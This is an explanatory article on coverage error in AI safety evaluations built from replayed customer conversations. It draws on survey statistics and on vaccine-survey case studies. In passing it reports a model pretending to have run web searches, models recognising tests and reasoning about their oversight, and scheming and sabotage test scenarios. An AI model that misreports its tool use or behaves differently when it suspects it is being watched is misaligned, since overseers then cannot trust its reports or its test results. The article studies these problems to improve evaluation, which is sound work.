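# Coverage error in AI evaluation sets drawn from customer traffic

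## How customer conversations become a safety test

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves, and a developer usually runs it before releasing the model to the public. The developer gives the model a set of prompts and checks each response against a written standard, such as a rule against helping with violent crime or falsely claiming to have searched the web. When there are hundreds of thousands of responses, a second AI model, called a grader, checks them.

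The result is often a misbehaviour rate, the number of responses per 100,000 that break the standard. A rate of 39 for hateful content means that the grader marked 39 of every 100,000 responses as hateful. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing who was asking and what for. People who try to provoke a model get hateful text from it far more often than people who want a recipe, so the same model can have very different rates on different prompts.

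Developers increasingly take evaluation prompts from conversations that customers had with an earlier model. A traffic-derived evaluation set measures how the new model behaves for the people and uses in those conversations. If these differ from the people and uses the developer wants to know about, the estimate will be off. Survey statisticians call this coverage error.

### Why developers turned to real traffic

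Developers can only write tests for misbehaviours that someone has thought of. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, habitually used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They know of no other significant new misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. Their automated audit of replayed customer conversations would have caught calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one fairly common behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about rarer ones.

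Written tests also tend to over-represent problems, because their writers choose prompts that are likely to cause them. Models can also distinguish these tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts, each in a fresh session, and asked whether they came from real use or from a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests. For traditional tests, the rate was between 98.9% and 100% across a scenario designed to elicit scheming against the model's developers, a school mathematics competition and a set of software repairs. The model's reasoning relied on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

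The same team counted how often GPT-5.2's private reasoning turned, unprompted, to how it was being overseen, which they call metagaming. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, compared with 62% of the scheming scenarios and 76% of tests that tempt a model to score well without doing the task. The rate was only 1.5% on the mathematics competition, even though GPT-5.2 had identified nearly all of those transcripts as tests when asked. The concern is therefore greatest for tests of alignment, where a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

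OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, gives an example of how a model's awareness of being tested can make results hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put Astra through six scenarios designed to draw out deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its Claude Sonnet 5 model appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

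Models sometimes suspect a test in replayed traffic too. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is loose because several models produced it. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a judge model saw the original and the replay side by side and took the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. The near-perfect match for GPT-5.2 was in ordinary chat and may not carry over to newer models doing long tasks with tools.

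### Deployment simulation

OpenAI calls the replay method deployment simulation. The forecast for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, shows how it works. By then, OpenAI had a log of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2.

The team first samples user messages uniformly from the eligible part of the log. It cuts each chosen conversation straight after the sampled message and discards everything later, including the reply from the old model, GPT-5.2. The remaining text, called the prefix, may be a single question or a long exchange that still contains the old model's earlier replies.

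GPT-5.4 then reads the prefix and writes the next response, in conditions as close to the live product as the team can arrange. This is easier for chat than for coding agents, which may make hundreds of calls to outside tools. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so for coding tasks another model simulates the tools, using the original transcript and a copy of the code to produce plausible results.

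An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The team adds what it finds to the list, then freezes a grading instruction for each category. GPT-5.4 had 20 categories, including hate, self-harm and lying about tools. The grader labels only the final response in each conversation. If it finds K offending responses among N, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is close to K/N but stays above zero even when K is zero.

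Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate when a new model X answers prefixes from an older model Y's log. They use it to forecast r(X), the rate once X is live with its own customers. The two rates can differ because the simulated conditions are imperfect and because X's customers may ask different things than Y's did.

In the last step, after release, the team runs the same graders over real traffic. For GPT-5.4, this was about 700,000 conversations from March 12 to March 26, 2026. The team checks whether the list missed any important misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast came. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

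The new model writes only one response and the user never answers it, so this simplified test can't show whether a customer would have pushed back or been drawn further in. The team kept to a single turn because preliminary experiments with several simulated turns did not improve the estimates much.

### Three ways of choosing the conversations

Drawing prompts from real traffic makes a test harder for a model to recognise as a test, however the prompts are chosen. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests already came from production traffic. The choice of conversations determines what the result measures, and OpenAI's system cards contain three kinds of test set.

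Challenging prompts are conversations that OpenAI selected because its existing models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card both warn that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. Representative prompts are drawn at random from a defined log and are used in deployment simulation. The GPT-5.5 card reports that the model broke the harassment policy on 17.8% of the challenging prompts in that category, roughly 300 times the rate OpenAI estimated from representative prompts, which was about 0.056% of conversation turns.

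One might hope to convert between the two with some fixed factor. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 rule that out.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Measured rate after release, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
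| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

A new model can pass a test set built from old failures and still fail on other prompts. In the challenging set, GPT-5.4 failed on violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content, but in production it failed on violence about an eighth as often as on sexual content. It also passed every challenging prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, yet still failed in that category with customers.

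Challenging prompts do allow models to be compared on the same hard cases. OpenAI used them to conclude that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and, in the Astra card, that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a comparison can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the choice of prompts. GPT-5.5's pass rate on hate was 86.8%, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows, so the fault was in the grading and a better sample would not have fixed it.

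Representative prompts support claims about frequency, but those claims have limits. The 0.056% figure applies only to traffic like GPT-5.4's at one moment. It leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects the rate in the live product to be lower. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4's real responses with replayed ones on the same traffic and reported "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. In its experiments, it did not expect to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. This is a good reason to keep the challenging sets, because a random sample would contain very few of the rare conversations where a mistake could be grave.

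The Astra card includes a replay of a narrower log of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both models received the same tasks, so the 53% drop is decent evidence that Astra behaves better on that sort of work. Astra's rate of 63 per 100,000 covers only OpenAI employees' tasks that used a tool and left enough of a record to reconstruct. OpenAI cautions against reading it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

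The remaining kind of set consists of conversations that users flagged as wrong. OpenAI uses them to study hallucination, which means confidently stating falsehoods. On these conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each response. For Astra, OpenAI also checked whether the model repeated the mistake the user had reported. OpenAI does not present the results in either card as a rate of hallucination in ordinary use.

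Flagged conversations also omit errors that fooled everybody, because a user has to notice an error and take the trouble to report it. They favour new models too. If a conversation enters the set because an old model got it wrong, a new model that is no more accurate overall, but wrong about different things, will still look like an improvement. Challenging prompts favour new models in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the Astra card, where it expects older models to do worse on a set of attack prompts because the attacks were designed to beat them.

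Other developers have published similar work in less detail. Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models, released in 2025, on real conversations about suicide, self-harm and mental health struggles that users had shared through a feedback button. The new model took over partway through each conversation, after an older Claude model had sometimes responded poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 only 36%. On single written messages with a clear risk, the same two models scored 98.6% and 97.2%, so the gap between them was far larger on the real conversations. Anthropic says the test measures recovery from a bad start and does not show how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning of a chat. xAI measured hallucination in Grok 4.1 on a stratified sample of information-seeking queries from its production traffic, meaning it sampled separately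 from several groups of queries.

Outside researchers generally cannot do any of this, because the logs are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free use of OpenAI's models and agreed to the release of their transcripts. About two thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even a random sample of WildChat does not fairly represent how people use AI now.

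### Population, frame and sample

Survey statisticians have names for the parts of this problem. Suppose a pollster wants to know how a town will vote, and calls 1,000 people picked at random from the telephone directory. The town's voters are the target population, the group the pollster wants to draw a conclusion about. The directory is the sampling frame, the list the names come from. The 1,000 people are the sample. Picking at random makes the sample resemble the directory, apart from chance differences. The directory can still differ from the electorate, because voters without a listed number are missing from it and will never get a call.

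In the GPT-5.4 forecast, the target population was every response the model would write for ChatGPT's customers. The frame was the eligible part of the GPT-5.2 log, which held only some of the conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. The sample came from about 200,000 conversations between December 11, 2025 and January 31, 2026.

A directory lists people, more or less once each, but a chat log lists messages, so someone who sends 300 messages a week has a hundred times the chance of selection of someone who sends three. Sampling from the log suits questions about responses, such as how many in 100,000 are hateful, but not questions about people, such as what share of users will ever receive a hateful response. Questions about people need a different target population and a frame that lists users.

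Williams and colleagues argue that with representative prefixes, coverage depends largely on simulating enough conversations and auditing them well. That seems right for conversations within the log. But they also make the much narrower claim that their production estimates best represent the filtered traffic they could use. A random sample of the log leaves out customers who arrive after the release and people who never let OpenAI use their conversations. It may also include few conversations with the people a bad answer might harm most, if they rarely wrote to the old model.

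## What coverage error is, and why a larger sample does not remove it

Suppose a developer correctly graded every response in a customer log. Any difference between the log's misbehaviour rate and the rate across all the use the developer wanted to know about would be coverage error, because neither chance nor bad grading could have contributed to it.

Undercoverage means units in the target population are missing from the frame, like the voters without a listed telephone number. Overcoverage means the frame contains units outside the target population or lists some units twice.

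### The size of the error

Let f be the share of all use that the log covers, C the misbehaviour rate in the covered use, and U the rate in the uncovered use. The true rate T is the average of C and U, with each counting in proportion to its share:

T = fC + (1 − f)U

Subtracting both sides from C gives the bias of the log:

C − T = (1 − f)(C − U)

The bias is the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered rates.

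In an invented example, a log covers 85% of a model's use. The model fails 3 times per 100,000 turns in that part and 12 times per 100,000 in the other 15%, where a turn is one response. The true rate is 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 12 = 4.35 per 100,000. The rate in the log is 3, which is too low by 0.15 × (12 − 3) = 1.35.

A developer may be able to estimate f, the share of responses covered, because it can count conversations that it is not allowed to read. Estimating U, the failure rate among uncovered responses, is much harder. When failures are rare, the measured rate can be far from the true rate even if f is high. In the example, the true rate would be 2.55 per 100,000 if no uncovered response failed and about 15,000 per 100,000 if every one did. The second figure is implausible, but a much lower U can still matter. If the model failed 400 times per 100,000 in the uncovered 1% of use, a log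 covering the other 99% would miss more than half of all failures.

Overcoverage adds a separate term. If a share g of the log does not belong to the target, and the model fails there at rate V, the log's rate shifts by g(V − C). Suppose 1% of the log in the example came from the developer's staff, who were trying to make the model fail and got 300 failures per 100,000. The log's rate would rise from 3 to about 6 per 100,000, turning the underestimate into an overestimate.

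### What a larger sample does

Developers usually grade a random sample of the log. A sample of one million turns from the log in the example would contain about 30 failures, with a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side, so it runs from about 1.9 to 4.1 failures per 100,000 turns and excludes the true rate of 4.35.

| Turns sampled from the log | Expected failures | Typical 95% interval, per 100,000 | Chance that the interval contains 4.35 | Typical total error, per 100,000 |
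|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 0 to 6.4 | 80% | 2.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 32% | 1.46 |
| 10,000,000 | 300 | 2.7 to 3.3 | practically zero | 1.36 |

The last column combines the bias and the sampling noise by adding their squares and taking the square root. For a million turns, this is √(1.35² + 0.55²) = 1.46. Going from 100,000 turns to a million is worthwhile because it cuts the total error by a third. Adding another nine million cuts it by only 7%, and no sample from this log can bring it below 1.35.

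As the sample grows, the estimate gets slightly better but the interval gets worse. The interval describes how much the result would vary between random samples of the same log, so it narrows towards 3. With 100,000 turns, the developer would at least know that the estimate was rough.

### Coverage among the other errors

Survey methodologists treat coverage error as one part of total survey error, the full difference between an estimate and the truth. Sampling error comes from grading only part of the frame. Nonresponse occurs when a selected unit yields no usable data, such as a coding task whose record is too incomplete to replay. Measurement error means recording the wrong value, as OpenAI's grader did when it marked permitted translations as hateful. Processing error occurs later, for instance if a script files harassment results under hate.

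Eckman and Kreuter, in *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*, describe full coverage as giving every member of the target population a known, positive probability of selection, and full response as every selected, eligible case taking part. A customer who never lets the developer use their conversations has no chance of selection, which is undercoverage. If a customer deletes a conversation after the developer has sampled it, that is nonresponse. Both could cause the same bias, but the developer can count the nonresponse because it knows which conversations it tried to use.

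Reducing one kind of error can leave another unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts total survey error to tests that AI models grade, calling it "total evaluation error". In Messing's experiment, three judge models graded 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using several wordings of the instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

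Conventional confidence intervals leave out this variation, and they too become less reliable as the data grow. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. At 2,000 matches, a nominal 95% interval based on a single judge and wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Messing's corrected interval contained it at least 95% of the time.

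That correction works because several judges can grade the same responses, which makes their disagreement visible. But regrading gives no information about prompts that are missing from the set. Messing acknowledges this limit and calls it coverage error, giving the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so produces precise but incomplete estimates. In the log example, allowing for disagreement between judges would widen the interval around 3, perhaps enough to include 4.35, but the interval would narrow around 3 again as the developer added judges and turns.

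### The error as a correlation

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample average in a form that makes it easier to see how useful a large but selective data set is. The derivation assigns two numbers to every turn in the target population. R is 1 if the turn is in the log and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the response fails and 0 if not. The average of R is f, and the average of Y is T. The product RY is 1 only for failures inside the log, so its average is fC, where C is the failure rate in the log.

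The covariance of R and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is fC − fT. Dividing by f gives

C − T = Cov(R, Y) / f

A correlation, ρ, is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and σ stands for that of Y. Replacing the covariance with ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ gives Meng's identity:

C − T = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

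Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the conversations got into the log, provided the recorded values of Y are correct. In the example, σ is about 0.0066 and √(0.15/0.85) is about 0.42, so an error of −1.35 per 100,000 implies a correlation of about −0.005. The correlation is negative because turns in the log fail less often than turns outside it.

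The identity also gives an effective sample size. A simple random sample of n turns from all use, inside and outside the log, has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to the complete log's error of 1.35 per 100,000 gives n ≈ 239,000. Even if the log held billions of turns, it would be no more accurate than 239,000 turns drawn at random from all use. Because failures are rare, a sample of that size would contain only about ten.

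Here R records whether a turn is in the log, and f is 0.85. The random draw of a million turns happens later and adds its own error. The identity would also hold if R recorded whether a turn is in the final sample, but the correlation would then be hard to interpret. If all use came to a billion turns, a sample of a million would make f equal to 0.001, and the same bias would correspond to a correlation of about −0.00006. That is 75 times smaller in magnitude than the correlation for the log, so the log would seem to have improved even though it had not changed.

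Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large online survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The log in the example has nearly the same correlation but gives a far more accurate estimate because it covers 85% of its population.

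A larger sample helps to the extent that it covers a larger share of the population. Meng compares a 1% survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records covering 80% of the population. The records would give the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included and the value measured was more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. If the records covered only half the population, that limit would fall to about 13 times. A developer therefore has more reason to widen the log than to draw more turns from it, as long as the added conversations do not make the selection much more biased.

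A large sample can also create false confidence, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is ρ√(N − 1), where N is the size of the target population. With a billion turns of use, the estimate from the complete log in the example would be off by 154 of these standard errors.

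A developer cannot calculate ρ from the data set alone, because everything in it has R equal to 1. Pollsters eventually get an election result to compare with their sample. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) uses the results of the 2024 US presidential election to calculate the correlation in each state. A developer who checks a forecast against traffic after release has no equivalent if the same kinds of conversation are missing from both logs, because the two figures could match perfectly and both be wrong.

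### Whether a small correlation is harmless

A log may not be good enough even if its defect is a correlation of only −0.005, which most researchers would treat as zero.

The usual scale for judging correlations is misleading when failures are rare. When two variables can each take only the values 0 and 1, their averages limit how strong the correlation between them can be, and Meng gives the exact bounds. With 85% coverage and a true failure rate of 4.35 per 100,000, the correlation cannot go below about −0.016, which it would reach only if every failure lay outside the log. The example's correlation is 31% of the way to this limit, and the log understates the true rate by the same 31%.

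Whether a 31% error matters depends on the decision. A developer who only needs to know that failures are below 100 per 100,000 can ignore it. If the limit for release is 4 per 100,000, the log makes a model that exceeds the limit appear comfortably below it. The bias in failures per 100,000 is a better guide than the correlation to whether the error matters.

### What happened in vaccine surveys

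Coverage problems are usually hard to demonstrate because nobody knows the true value. Covid vaccination was an exception because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an official count of first doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with that count.

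| Survey | Typical size | Where respondents came from | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Addresses with a known mobile number or email | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The official count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would be between 14 and 20 percentage points and Household Pulse's between 11 and 17, so the conclusion would stand. The 95% intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Those from Household Pulse excluded it in almost every wave, and Facebook's were too narrow to see on a graph. In April 2021, a week of the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than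 ten people would.

Weighting, which gives more influence to answers from under-represented groups, did not remove the error in the large surveys. Household Pulse's weights included education and race, but it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Facebook's weights included neither, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, two of Facebook's weighting variables. The reweighted wave overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook's survey over the same period. This suggests that how the surveys recruited people mattered more than which weights they used.

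The 17-point figure is total error, so it includes the effects of who chose to reply and how they understood the question, as well as coverage. Some direct evidence on coverage comes from Ipsos, which gave internet access and tablets to panel members who had none at home. Twenty-one of them answered one of the waves, and leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point. That is a lot for 1% of the sample, but far too little to explain the gap between the surveys.

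Bradley and colleagues also show that the effect of biased selection depends on the stage at which it happens. Household Pulse drew a random sample of addresses that had contact details, then waited for replies. The relevant population was 255 million adults if the households without contact details were unusual, but about one million if only the people who ignored the survey were. Since the error grows with the square root of the population, the same correlation would cause about 16 times as much error in the first case. A log that omits certain customers resembles the first case, because the omission comes before any sampling.

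Results elsewhere point the same way, though small surveys are not always accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the international version of the Facebook survey with a smaller survey in India. The Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, compared with 2,700 respondents and 14% for the smaller survey. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* finds significant errors in 29 of 34 German vaccination surveys. Of these, 24 gave too high a figure and five too low, so the direction of the error also varied.

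### Comparing two models on the same log

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to an earlier draft of the American study. They helped design and run the Facebook survey, and they accept that it overstated vaccination, but they argue that the draft evaluated it on the wrong task. The survey was meant to detect local rises in symptoms and follow trends, and a constant bias does not distort a trend. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021, whereas the draft had put the survey's effective sample size at 20.

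They also show that Meng's correlation can change even when the selection stays the same. In their model, one group is both more willing to get vaccinated and more likely to answer surveys. As vaccination spreads, the correlation grows, although everyone's chance of answering stays the same. Similarly, if a new AI model halved both failure rates in the log example, to 1.5 and 6, the correlation would shrink from −0.0049 to −0.0034, although the log would be as selective as before. This is a good reason not to use the correlation as a quality score for logs.

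The argument about trends matters more to developers, who often care most about whether a new model is safer than the old one. Applying the bias formula to each model and subtracting gives the error in the measured change, which equals the uncovered share times the difference between the changes in failure rate for covered and uncovered use. If both failure rates halve, the log correctly shows a 50% improvement. It shows a fall of 1.5 per 100,000 instead of the true 2.2 or so, but the developer would still choose the right model.

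Now suppose the new model fails less in the uses the developer can see, going from 3 to 2, and more in the others, going from 12 to 18. Failures in the log fall by a third, but the true rate rises from 4.35 to 4.40. Comparing models on the same log is therefore safe only if improvements carry over to use outside it, and training on problems found in the log could make that less likely. In the vaccine case, Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys got the direction of the trend right but exaggerated the rise in vaccination, with errors that grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points in May.

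### When missing conversations cause no bias

The bias formula gives zero whenever C equals U, even if the log covers very little. A developer who kept a random tenth of all conversations would miss 90% of use but have no coverage bias on average. Lepkowski notes in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries* that in some real surveys, failing to observe part of the population made no difference. The bias can also disappear by chance if a log misses high-risk and low-risk use in the right proportions, but a change in either would bring it back.

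C and U must be equal for each kind of misbehaviour separately. A log could represent all use well for lying about tools but badly for self-harm. Bradley and colleagues point out that one biased result is enough to prove a survey unrepresentative, while one accurate result does not prove that its other results are accurate. So a forecast that matches the outcome for a common failure is weak evidence that forecasts for a rare one will be accurate.

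Knowing how much is missing is not enough to calculate the bias either. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* explains how the bureau checks one of its large surveys by dividing the survey's population estimate for a group by an independent estimate. A developer could calculate something similar by comparing its log with its total traffic, but this would give only f, not U. To argue that the bias is negligible, the developer needs evidence from outside the log, or a good reason to think that whatever removed the conversations was unrelated to how the model behaved in them. A storage fault that wiped every tenth conversation would be such a reason, but a customer's decision to keep conversations private would not, since people may make that choice because of what they want to discuss.

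## Which conversations the log leaves out

Before forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour, Williams and colleagues filtered ChatGPT's traffic to keep only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They then dropped Temporary Chats (a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history), the traffic of OpenAI's own employees, and every conversation with a file attached. They also dropped everything from Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. They do not report how much traffic each filter removed, so outsiders cannot work out what share of use the log covers.

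The reason for each filter matters. A developer can fix a limitation of its own software, but it cannot override a customer's refusal.

### Products

Leaving out a product causes coverage error only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about that product. Williams and colleagues forecast rates for ChatGPT, so Codex tasks are outside their target population. But if someone quotes the same rates as a measure of GPT-5.4's safety in general, leaving out the other products is undercoverage.

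For that broader claim, the missing API traffic is probably the worst gap. It includes everyone who uses a tutoring app, a companion app or a shop's help desk built on the model, many of whom may not know whose model they are talking to. The developers of these products also give the model their own instructions, so it may behave differently even when the user's message is the same. The log also leaves out people at work in large organisations, who use Enterprise, and programmers who hand over long tasks to Codex.

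Requiring permission excludes more business use than the list of products suggests. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. It is off by default for the API and for Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, so a log that follows these settings also leaves out most small firms, universities and clinics. Organisations can opt in, and OpenAI tells API customers who do so that their data will "inform future evaluation and training of models". Any business conversations in such a log therefore come from organisations that chose to share them.

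Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated October 2026) make a similar distinction between consumers and businesses. The table shows when each company uses conversations to improve its models.

| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Temporary or incognito chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organisation opts in | No, unless the user saves the chat |
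| Anthropic | Only if the user allows it, with exceptions for feedback and safety reviews | No, unless the customer gives feedback or permission | No |
| Google | Yes for adults, unless they turn off a setting called Keep Activity | No under most work plans | No |

Google may still use chats from work accounts that lack its enterprise-grade protections, including those on Essentials Starter and Workspace Individual. The business use that remains in its log probably leans towards individuals and very small firms.

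These policies cover training and improving models, and Anthropic and Google do not state in theirs whether the same rules apply to evaluation sets. OpenAI's researchers applied the model-improvement setting to their evaluation. A developer that allowed itself wider access for safety testing would have a more complete log, but it would need to tell its users.

### Privacy choices

Where sharing is on by default, the log includes everyone who never looked at the setting. It leaves out the people who turned sharing off, and they may discuss different things from the rest.

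Users who turn off logging may also differ from those who leave it on for practical reasons. Google disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other services when a user turns off Keep Activity. People who rely on those connections have a strong reason to leave it on, so the log probably over-represents them.

A parent who links accounts with a teenager controls whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations. An older OpenAI help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed this setting as off by default, while the newer *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists it as on. A change like this could bring a whole group of users into the log between two releases, which could shift the measured failure rate even if the model had not changed. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the reasons older traffic can be a poor guide to a new deployment.

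Some conversations enter the log despite an opt-out. OpenAI may use a whole conversation if an opted-out user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google makes a similar exception, which extends to the last 24 hours of the user's chats. If an evaluation set followed these rules, opted-out users would appear in it only when a response had pleased or annoyed them enough to rate it. Selection would then depend directly on how the model behaved, which would make these conversations especially unreliable for estimating a failure rate.

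Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review, whatever the user chose, to improve how it detects breaches of its usage policy. Including these conversations could distort an evaluation set too. Suppose that 80% of conversations come from users who give permission and 20% from users who don't, and that Anthropic's systems flag one conversation in 1,000 in both groups. A set containing everything from the first group, but only the flagged conversations from the second, would have 1.25 flagged conversations per 1,000, a quarter too many. OpenAI has a comparable exception for Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, where it may use an opted-out person's sessions to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. A developer who wants representative prompts should leave out conversations that are available only through these exceptions.

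Users can also withdraw conversations later. Opting out of training at OpenAI affects only new conversations, but at Anthropic it also removes earlier chats from future training, according to *How long do you store my data?* OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for legal or security reasons. These losses should be small in a set drawn from recent weeks but could be serious in an old archive. Google deletes activity after 18 months by default but keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years. Its two-year-old chats would therefore be mostly reviewed ones and those from users who chose a longer retention period.

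### Do people hide sensitive topics?

People may use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, where a bad answer could do more harm than usual. Google suggests temporary chats for information that a user does not want Gemini to remember, and both OpenAI and Google ask users not to enter anything in ordinary chats that they would not want a reviewer to see.

The mode also has more mundane uses. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can switch off memory and custom instructions there, which suits someone who wants an answer unaffected by earlier conversations. Others may want to keep a one-off question out of their history.

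Many sensitive conversations stay in the log. In the filtered traffic that Williams and colleagues graded after GPT-5.4's release, the model encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 responses and reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2. These figures don't measure how many people took sensitive conversations elsewhere.

None of the three companies' policies gives figures on what people discuss in temporary chats, and Williams and colleagues did not compare temporary chats with ordinary ones. These sources therefore do not measure whether the log loses sensitive topics, although that is plausible.

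Suppose temporary chats make up 2% of use. If failures were five times as common there as in logged chats, the log would understate the overall failure rate by about 7%. For the log to miss half of all failures, the failure rate in temporary chats would have to be 49 times the rate in logged chats. A gap that large seems far-fetched for a common fault like lying about tools, but it is easier to imagine for a rare harm that people are ashamed to discuss.

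The companies might be able to find out whether temporary chats differ from other chats. OpenAI can keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days as a safety measure, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. During that time, they could automatically count topics and failures and publish only the totals. It is less clear whether this would be consistent with what they promised their users.

### Technical limits

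Williams and colleagues dropped conversations with attachments because their software could not process them. This excludes people who photograph a rash, upload a tenancy agreement or ask what their blood test results mean. The model may also make different kinds of mistakes in these conversations, such as misreading a number in a scanned table.

The users had given permission, so OpenAI could ask staff to grade some of these conversations by hand, but fixing the software is the better remedy because a small sample would reveal only large differences. If 300 responses contained no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000, which is far above most of the rates in the study.

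The study's Codex replays had a different technical limit. The team drew about 120,000 employee tasks from traffic for which it had the complete state of the code. The replays give no information about tasks without that record, which may have been messier or more dependent on outside systems.

Sometimes a conversation stays in the log but loses part of what the user shared. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the chat. Google uses the transcripts from Gemini's live mode but does not use the audio or video by default. A transcript might contain the question "Is this safe to take?" without the picture of the pill bottle. A new model tested on the transcript alone may look safer or more careless than it would have with the picture.

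### Age limits and privacy law

Age limits and some laws keep some people from using the product. According to *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, and new laws in certain US states make app stores verify ages and pass them on. OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 for teenagers' linked accounts. Google does not offer Gemini to children with supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

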